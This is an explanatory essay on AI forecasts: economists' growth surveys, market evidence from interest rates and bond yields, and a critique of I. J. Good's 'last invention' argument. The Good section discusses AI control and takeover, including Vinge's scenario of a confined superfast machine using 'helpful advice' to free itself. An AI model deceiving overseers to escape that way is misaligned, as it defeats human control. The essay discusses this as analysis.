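Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by the slow spread of earlier technologies such as electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The respondents with the highest forecasts put more weight on scientific breakthroughs, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary by the Forecasting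 Research Institute, which ran the survey.

Economists forecast more dramatic changes in work and wealth. In the rapid scenario, they expect the share of American adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would account for about 10 million of the people lost from the workforce. They also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% and the highest share since the late 1930s.

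Karger and colleagues think respondents may have relied too much on the historical data the survey displayed next to each question. That would matter most for the rapid scenario, because the past contains nothing like it.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

Tom Cunningham, who later helped to organise "We Must Act Now", argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If he is right, economists who expected equally capable AI would forecast similar growth. The survey can test this, because each respondent gave a probability for each scenario and a growth forecast for it.

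Karger and colleagues found that about 84% of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 came from individual economists' own uncertainty. Another 16% came from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3% from differences in the probabilities they gave to the scenarios. An economist with typical views who became certain of the rapid scenario would raise their growth forecast for those years only from 2.5% to 3.3%.

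This comparison is less clear for the 2040s. Two economists could agree about AI in 2030 but expect very different AI in 2045, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about effects. Respondents may also have imagined different AI abilities when they read the same scenario, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. But such errors would have to be enormous to reverse the result, given the gap between 16% and 0.3%. Faster progress in AI will probably not make economists' forecasts converge unless economists also see its effects on the economy.

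### How 3.5% compares with the Industrial Revolution

Growth of 3.5% a year would be faster than Britain's during its Industrial Revolution, when income per head grew by no more than about 2% a year. But American growth starts from a much higher baseline, since government and private forecasters typically expect long-run growth of 1.7% a year in the United States.

| Change in growth | Before | After | Percentage points added | Multiple |
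|---|---|---|---|---|
| British income per head, before 1760 to after 1830 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| American GDP, economists' median in the rapid scenario | 1.7% | 3.5% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| American GDP, AI experts' median in the rapid scenario | 1.7% | 5.3% | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| American GDP, economists' 90th percentile in the rapid scenario | 1.7% | 7.0% | 5.3 | 4.1 |

The economists' median therefore adds about as many percentage points to growth as the British Industrial Revolution did but multiplies it by only a third as much. The British figures are per head and the American ones are totals, but this makes little difference. If the American population grows by 0.3% a year, the economists' multiple is 2.3 per head instead of 2.1.

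The total change would also be fairly small at first. By 2050, the economy in the rapid scenario is 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast, which is about as much as the American economy has grown since 2016. Matching the worldwide Industrial Revolution would take far longer. At 3.5% annual growth, output would take 154 years to rise 200-fold, as gross world product did between 1800 and 2000.

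In the rapid scenario, economists expect total factor productivity to grow by 2.5% a year by the late 2040s, compared with about 1% now. That is just short of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI of at least three times the historical average. By most of these measures, the median economist expects a smaller transition than the Industrial Revolution even if AI surpasses people at most work by 2030. The forecasts stop in 2050, so they don't cover whether the change would be more permanent.

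### Why economists might still sign the July statement

These forecasts can be consistent with many economists' decision to sign "We Must Act Now" five months later. "We Must Act Now" only warns of what could happen, whereas a median forecast describes the middle of the range. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and in that scenario the typical economist saw a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 1.4% chance, not counting the possibility that such AI arrives after 2030. Someone could reasonably want the government to prepare for a danger that unlikely, just as people insure their houses against fire.

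The signatories also chose to sign, so they are probably more worried than economists in general. Nobel laureates were prominent among them but are almost absent from the survey. And people can support the statement because they fear job losses and inequality, which economists expect in the rapid scenario even though they don't expect explosive growth. The survey and the statement are therefore compatible, but the survey is much better evidence of what a typical economist thinks will happen.

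Progress in AI between February and July probably explains less. In February 2026, a separate panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents did, but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

### Ranking AI among past technologies

That panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It asked them to compare AI's effect on society by 2040 with the effects of earlier technologies, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026.

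| Level on Silver's scale | Examples | Experts' average probability | Superforecasters' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower: at most a technology of the decade | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

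Experts' estimate of the chance that AI would reach at least level 9 rose slightly, from 32% in the summer of 2025 to 35% in 2026. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but it barely rose for the public.

The 35% is the chance that AI will be at least *comparable* to the Industrial Revolution. Level 9 also includes the printing press, which most people would consider a smaller change. Only level 10 clearly means a bigger transition than the Industrial Revolution, and experts gave it an 11% chance.

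These answers still suggest far larger effects than the growth forecasts do, although the panel includes economists. AI could change society profoundly through politics, war or relationships while GDP grew normally. But calling AI a technology of the millennium is also easier than forecasting 15% growth, because experts can do it without working out what it implies for the economy. The growth forecasts are more useful for judging the size of an economic transition, while the panel's rankings are more useful for judging the effects that GDP leaves out.

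The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If they ever agree, the median forecast for the date of agreement is 2050. The definition covers only non-physical work. AI must do that work better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

In an early result from the panel, the institute reported that experts gave a "rapid" scenario a 23% chance by 2030. It changed the wording after a reader pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that scenario when 2030 came. Someone who is sure that 23% of panellists will choose it would answer 23%, while believing there is almost no chance that most of them will. The 23% therefore can't be compared with the 14% in Karger and colleagues' survey, which is a probability.

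### Older surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives the median answer as 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2059 in one from 2022. In a survey of 2,778 researchers held about a year later and published in 2024, the median was 12 years earlier, at 2047.

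Economists used to expect human-level AI later than AI researchers did. In another survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected it before 2050 and the median economist after 2070, though the answers depended on how the question was worded. The form of the question can matter just as much for growth forecasts. In 2023, 64% of a group of European economists chose the answer that AI would raise world growth to between 4% and 6% a year over the next decade, but many commented that they expected a smaller rise.

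### How accurate forecasts have been

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

People who follow AI closely have made better forecasts. Epoch AI scored the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, so they expected far faster progress than most economists did.

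| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
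| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests but underestimated revenue by nearly half. Part of the error came from the outdated starting figure they saw. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many of them assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion. They also expected public concern about AI to grow much more than it did.

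In October 2026, Todd reviewed the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. He calculates that events they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Like most others, Todd had underestimated progress himself. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September 2026.

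The least accurate forecasts were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, 28 years after OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them.

However, Todd and most of the other forecasters he reviewed were right that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now. This gives some support to economists who think that AI's abilities and its economic effects are very different things, but it is a weak test because almost everyone made the same forecast, including people who expect explosive growth later. Similarly, someone who correctly predicted in 1775 that Watt's steam engine would not raise British growth within two years would not have shown any insight into the nineteenth century.

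Forecasters have also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. People are paying for AI sooner than expected, though the sums are still too small to change national growth. Given how often forecasters have been too cautious about AI's abilities, it would be reasonable to put the chance of rapid progress above the economists' 14%. But nobody has a comparable record of forecasting how such AI affects an economy.

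### What interest rates should show

One reason to look for forecasts in market prices is that investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money when they are wrong. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that the most useful price is the long-term real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation.

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and may want to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have less reason to save too, since they won't be there to spend the money. Either way, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay higher rates. Economists summarise this in a version of the Ramsey rule:

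*r* = ρ + *m* + γ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%.

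Share prices are a less useful guide than interest rates, which would rise if investors expected either explosive growth or extinction. Expected extinction would lower share prices, but faster growth could move them either way, because it would raise companies' future profits while higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today.

In 2023, real interest rates for loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. To check the theory, they used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89, and found that long-term real rates are higher when people expect faster growth. But expected growth was nowhere near 30% in any of these countries, so the prediction for explosive growth still depends on the theory.

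Rates have risen since then. The American 30-year real rate was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its normal range, as Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He attributes much of the rise since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation. Borrowing to build data centres has probably contributed too. He thinks current rates are strong evidence against 30% growth in the near future but can't show whether investors expect 5% growth instead of 2 or 3%.

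Even for explosive growth, interest rates are a better guide to whether investors think it likely than to whether they see a small chance of it. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that money will be worthless to them in 30 years, because they will be either dead or so rich that they don't need it. A bond that pays out in 30 years then loses 10% of its value, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. Investors could easily attribute that rise to something else. A 50% chance would raise the yield by 2.3 points, which would be hard to miss. Current rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely soon, but they are compatible with a 10% chance.

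### Why faster growth might not raise rates

The theory also leaves out some reasons to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of the same goods, people would have little reason to save for a richer future. But someone who expects treatments for ageing to go on sale in 15 years has an excellent reason to save for them.

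The simplest form of the theory also treats everyone as one person who shares in the gains. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model without this assumption, which he explains in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In it, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the gains go mostly to shareholders, while the people whose savings determine the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI will want to save more, however fast the economy grows.

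Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In its model, interest rates rise as people compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives. The effect of AI on interest rates therefore depends heavily on who people expect to own it. Low rates would be stronger evidence against explosive growth if investors expected everyone to share the gains.

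### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines American government bond yields in the days around AI news, which reduces the influence of other factors. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released major models. On average, long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

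Many other things moved bond markets in those years. To see whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, only about 4% of draws would give a result as extreme, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13%, which is too high to rule out chance. The fall in yields is therefore fairly good evidence of a short-term reaction, but weaker evidence of a lasting one.

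They also sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that seemed to show faster AI progress, which makes it more likely that investors were responding to AI and not to something else that happened at the same time.

In the simplest model, the result implies that an average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. It would be strange for investors to expect slower growth because AI had improved faster than expected. They might have become less afraid of a catastrophe, but it isn't possible to tell from the yields which belief changed.

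Other explanations, including Maresca's model, allow investors to expect faster growth. Another is that the gains from AI go to rich households, which save a larger share of their income and buy more bonds. Howard Kung, James Paron and Hanno Lustig think the reason is that faster growth would raise tax revenue a lot but government spending only a little, so government debt would become safer and investors would accept a lower return. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. If investors fully took this into account, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points.

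Some evidence suggests that the budget explanation isn't enough on its own. In an earlier version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on corporate bonds also fell, even though companies don't collect taxes. But corporate yields tend to follow government yields, so their fall doesn't rule out the budget explanation.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only the developer can run or rent out, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, so that ordinary savers become richer and save less. The budget explanation fits this pattern less well, because growth from open models would also raise tax revenue.

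The two readings imply small changes in expected growth, but in opposite directions. In the simplest model, an average release lowers expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points. On Kung and Paron's figures, the 0.09-point fall they report in ten-year yields would correspond to a rise in expected growth of about 0.01 points. Both changes are small compared with the 28-point increase needed for investors to go from expecting 2% growth to expecting 30%.

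## What the "last invention" claim says and why it is disputed

Growth forecasts can't settle whether AI will be humanity's last invention. Machines could do all the inventing, or people could still do some of it, whether the economy grows by 3% a year or 30%. The claim comes from an argument published in the 1960s by I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. People who quote Good usually leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

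### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that is far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
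3. Those machines would design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first machine will be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".
5. Therefore, the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good's conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a machine with enough intelligence can supply any invention people need.

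Good's definition of ultraintelligence covers every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so the second premise is hard to dispute. But few machines would qualify. A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but can't choose good research questions isn't ultraintelligent by this definition.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed that such a machine would arrive in 1978. He was more cautious in the 1965 paper, calling it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He reasoned that a machine that could match a person could probably be made ultraintelligent for about twice the price. The missed dates suggest that he badly underestimated how hard the machine would be to build, but they don't refute his argument, which is about what would happen once it existed.

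### The missing condition

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the filmmaker James Barrat points out that people almost always leave out the fourth premise. They also tend to omit the first sentence of Good's paper, where he wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat thinks Good saw better thinking as the only way out of dangers such as the nuclear arms race.

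History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* replaces a comma in Good's sentence with a full stop, which makes his conclusion unconditional. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies risks of human extinction, changes Good's "need" to "will", calling the machine the last invention that mankind "will ever make". Good's wording means that people could stop inventing, not that they would.

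Good was partly to blame for the confusion, because he left out the condition himself when he repeated the "last invention" phrase in his forecast for the twentieth century.

The condition is also rather strange. Good expected the machine to explain how people could control it, but they would have to trust its explanation before they had any way of controlling it. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes the condition in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and replies that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He imagines people locking up a machine that thinks a million times as fast as they do. Each hour would give it the equivalent of more than a century to think, which it could use to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

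The condition may become harder to meet as the other premises come true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI capable of building its own successors could increase the risk of people losing control, which would make ways to monitor AI and shape its behaviour much more important. Good also lost confidence, and in biographical notes from 1998 he suspected that "survival" in his first sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

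### Four meanings of one phrase

Good mixed several predictions together from the start. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people would hand over all scientific problems to machines and would no longer have to work, and that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

Later writers have used the phrase in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls AI the last invention people will need to make because it will do the inventing far better. He describes this as "a handing over of the baton" in Shah's interview *It's the ultimate invention*. The title of Barrat's book, subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, is a warning. In January 2026, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez used similar words for a catastrophe, saying AI could be the last technology humanity ever builds if nobody works out how to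 make it safe, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. Some recent writers keep Good's condition, as in Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*.

These uses, together with an older idea about the end of progress, give the phrase four meanings:

| Meaning | What it implies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People no longer need to invent | Machines can supply every invention people need | Good's 1965 paper |
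| People no longer invent | Human inventors give up or lose their jobs | CSER's retelling |
| Invention runs out | Neither people nor machines find anything important left to invent | Gunther Stent's prediction of an end to progress |
| Humanity ends | Nobody is left to invent anything | Barez's warning |

Evidence for one of these is rarely evidence for another. People still play chess although computers easily beat them, so they might also go on inventing when they no longer need to. Human invention could also dwindle while people still need it, for example if companies replaced their researchers with AI that was cheaper but had fewer original ideas.

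The prediction that invention will run out conflicts with Good's argument, in which machines keep inventing. Vinge thought progress might end in a kind of golden age if people *failed* to create superhuman intelligence, because computer hardware would become too complex for them to improve. He compared this to the future that the biologist Stent had predicted, and noted that Stent thought superhuman intelligence would be enough to prove his prediction wrong. A slowdown in science would therefore support Stent's prediction but would be little evidence of what an ultraintelligent machine could do.

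Whether AI could cause human extinction is also a separate question from whether it would be the last invention. AI could help someone make a deadly virus even if it couldn't cure any disease. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Even if he is right, AI may not be able to replace every inventor, and an AI that could wouldn't necessarily be dangerous. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argue that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously.

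Forecasts about AI research are also narrower than the "last invention" claim. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, akiranin reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to do AI research and development without human involvement by the end of 2028. Such AI would strongly support Good's second premise. But AI that can design its own successor might still be unable to develop a vaccine, and it might not be docile.

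### Is designing machines a single ability?

Building AI involves writing code, choosing experiments, collecting data, designing chips, running chip factories and judging the results. A system could be much better than people at some of these tasks and poor at others.

In a conference talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan discusses what it could mean if a company announced that its AI had built its own successor. It might only mean that a language model suggested many small changes, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. Software has been able to do something similar for years. At the other extreme, it could mean that AI has replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan expects self-improvement in the near future to bring gains mainly in qualities that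 are easy to measure, such as speed.

AI researcher François Chollet raised a more basic objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, partly because of a theorem that no method can beat random guessing across all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that most of those problems have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns.

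He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well only for coins with roughly that bias. Laplace's rule of succession can learn any fixed bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of heads before the first toss and about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin kept repeating the sequence heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate would approach one-third, while a person would soon notice the pattern and predict every toss. Laplace's rule works on more kinds of sequence than the fixed 73% estimate, and a person's judgment works on more still, though none of these methods can beat chance on a fair coin.

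This answers the theorem convincingly, because one method can be more general than another without being good at every conceivable problem. But it shows only that mathematics doesn't rule out a machine that is better than people at everything. The theorem has no bearing on whether anyone can build one.

### One person or a whole society

Chollet's better objection is that societies produce inventions, and individual brains play only a small part. Inventors rely on language, books, tools and other people's work. A brilliant person who grew up alone in the jungle would invent very little, and people with exceptionally high IQs rarely solve the world's great problems. If it takes billions of people thousands of years to create AI that is smarter than a person, Chollet sees no reason to think that AI could do the same alone.

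Good's argument has a gap because his definition of an ultraintelligent machine compares it with any one person, but a large group of people would have designed it. If a thousand people designed the first such machine, it could be a better designer than each of them and still be worse than all of them together.

The simplest reply is that an AI's owners could run a thousand copies of it. The copies could read the same books and use the same tools as people, but exchange information much faster. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people change history. But he points out that even a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one. The number of copies would depend on how much computing power the owners had.

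Yudkowsky offers two examples from games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Garry Kasparov won a chess match against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four masters. Large groups can clearly be inefficient. But games have fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can practise millions of times and learn from every result. A medical researcher, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether an idea worked.

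Go also provides evidence for the other side. In 2023, researchers showed that an amateur with modest computing skills could reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into unusual positions. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey uses this example in the Taipei Times (2026) to argue that machines that seem unbeatable can have weaknesses that people don't share. He adds that AI would make people unnecessary only if it outperformed people who use AI. Narayanan likewise sees a race between people with AI and AI acting alone, and he thinks people can win it.

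That is a fair correction to any comparison in which people work without AI, but people who work with it must still contribute something. Suppose a machine gets 95 out of 100 decisions right, and a person overrules it ten times. Even if the person corrects all five mistakes, the other five changes make correct decisions wrong, so the team does no better than the machine alone. People would need to know when not to overrule the machine, which may become harder as they understand less of its work.

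Some definitions of superintelligence avoid Chollet's objection. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS News that a group of AI systems smarter than all of humanity together would certainly qualify as superintelligence. Large teams wouldn't be a problem for this definition as they are for Good's, but such a group would be much harder to build than a machine that is merely better than any individual.

### Do better designers keep making better ones?

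The conclusion depends less on an intelligence explosion than Good's wording suggests. A machine that was already better than everyone at inventing would remove the need for people to invent, even if it never built a better machine. The explosion matters mainly for how quickly machines would leave people behind and how much they would eventually invent.

Good considered several obstacles to an intelligence explosion in his 1962 essay. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Machine intelligence might also have a limit, although he thought it more likely than not that there was none.

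Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says this doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His essay gives examples of such systems, including robots that make better robots and investors who reinvest their profits. He also argued that scientific progress is roughly linear. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous fifty years, and he saw no sign that mathematics was advancing much faster than in 1920.

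Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to slow a unified machine. He also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially, so improvement in complex systems isn't always linear. This is true, but steady exponential growth, like that of American income per head, isn't an explosion either. Barak, by contrast, thinks science has been accelerating, because scientists use discoveries to build better tools, such as computers for simulating physics.

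Yudkowsky's rough guess was that progress might be 50 times as fast if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times as fast but their experiments did not. Scarce computing power would then cancel 95% of the gain, but the acceleration would still be enormous. He had no data to support the figure of 50, and the growth models give very different answers depending on how far researchers can make up for scarce experiments.

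### What invention requires besides thought

Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, but much of invention happens in laboratories and factories. Narayanan notes that clinical trials of a new treatment often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Frey adds that manufacturing and regulatory approval would remain weak links if AI made early research much faster.

Frey also doubts that a machine could learn everything it needs from written records. Henry Ford's greatest achievement was arguably the way he organised production, and delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to his factories to study it. They couldn't learn it from drawings because the knowledge lay in the routines of the people on the shop floor. Companies could use cameras and microphones to record more of what workers do, but privacy laws might prevent this, and workers might not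 want to share what they know.

The objection goes back to Good's time. An editor's note in the book containing his 1962 essay suggested that human scientists might have an advantage on some very hard problems, because they could get clues from experiences that don't translate into machine language. The editor chose a weak example, psychical research, but the general point is similar to Frey's.

One reply is that someone who tests a machine's invention isn't the inventor. If AI designs a drug and people spend ten years testing it, they have done essential work, but AI has still done the inventing. Good's claim could therefore be true even if people are still busy running trials and building factories. Much of the disagreement between Good and Frey comes from Frey's broader meaning of "invention", in which a discovery becomes an invention only when it improves people's lives.

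But this reply is weaker when practical work produces new ideas. Engineers who find that a machine keeps jamming may redesign it, and Ford's production methods were inventions in the ordinary sense. To take over this kind of invention, AI would need robots or very good information about what happens on the factory floor. Both are possible, and robots could learn through practice, as workers do. But Good's argument starts from superior thinking and doesn't show that machines will have either.

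### What people would still need to invent

People may "need" to invent something because they can't get it any other way, or because inventing it is worth the effort. The second kind of need could last longer because of comparative advantage. While computing power is scarce, its owners would use it to design valuable things such as drugs and leave the design of toys to people, even if computers were better at both. People would still be useful inventors, but they could probably do without their own inventions. If computing became very cheap, hardly anyone would pay people to invent.

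Many people would invent things anyway, because they enjoy it. In science, they may also want to understand the answers. Narayanan argues that human understanding is central to the purpose of science, so a machine that only produced solutions would leave much of that purpose unmet. He expects new jobs for people who work out why a machine's solution is correct. Mathematicians often care more about the explanation than the result, though a patient who needs a cure may not care whether anyone understands it.

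Laws and institutions are a harder case. Juries, parliaments and pensions are human inventions too, and future societies will probably need new ones, especially if AI changes work and the distribution of power. A machine might design an excellent tax system, but people disagree about how much inequality is fair, and greater intelligence doesn't settle whose view should count. People may also want these decisions made by someone they can hold responsible and remove from office.

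Good expected machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, partly to deal with unemployment and other problems that the machines had caused. In his 1962 essay, he wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations. He left the decisions to people, but if they nearly always accepted the machine's suggestions because they couldn't judge them, they would be in charge only in name.

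Some people who expect AI to dominate invention still don't want it to govern. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer wrote in 2026 that AI could soon contribute more to progress than people in nearly every field, but that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Narayanan says a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be dystopian even if the AI had exactly the goals its designers intended. On these views, people should keep creating some institutions themselves, no matter how good machines become at designing them.

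Control over the machines is the most urgent exception. If the first ultraintelligent machine weren't docile, people would need at least one more invention, a way to control it. They might have very little time to develop one then, so developing it beforehand would be far safer.

### One invention or a long series

Good wrote about the *first* ultraintelligent machine as if there would be a clear moment when people had finished inventing. But today's AI is the result of many inventions in mathematics, software and chip design, and people already use AI to develop better AI. If AI's share of that work keeps rising gradually, nobody may be able to say which human invention was the last. The claim could still turn out to be true, just as tractors replaced horses in most farm work even though no single tractor was decisive.

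A gradual transition would also make it harder to test the claim by looking for a milestone. Narayanan distinguishes self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none implies another. A company could announce that it had achieved one of the four while people went on inventing much as before.

The condition about control is also harder to meet with a series of machines, because every generation would have to be docile. Good believed that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, according to principles he couldn't guess. If each generation independently had a 99% chance of being docile, the chance that 50 generations would all be docile would be about 60%. Good might have replied that a docile machine would help control its successor, which could make later generations safer than the first. But an undetected flaw could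 also pass from one generation to the next.

### Questions to ask about the claim

Anyone who calls AI the last invention should be able to answer these questions:

1. Does "last" mean that people could stop inventing, that they will stop, that nothing will be left to invent, or that humanity will end?
2. Does the machine have to surpass each person, or everyone working together with the best AI they can control?
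3. Does the claim cover drugs, factories and laws as well as software and mathematics?
4. Who will run the experiments, pay for them and put the results into use, and does any of that count as inventing?
5. How will people keep the machine and its successors under control, and how could they check the machine's own advice about it?
6. What would show that the claim was wrong, and by when?

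## How much research and invention AI already does

By December 2026, AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about a quarter of its own AI research and development. In medicine, a drug from generative AI had only just reached a Phase 3 trial for the first time. AI already does a good deal of inventing, but people chose the problem in each of these cases, and they still do most of the work outside a computer.

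### Three results in mathematics

The "last invention" claim is easiest to test in mathematics, because checking a proof doesn't require a laboratory. Software now does much of the checking. A person or, often, an AI model rewrites the argument in a programming language called Lean, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic logical rules. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

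On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on hundreds of open problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, nearly always as a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

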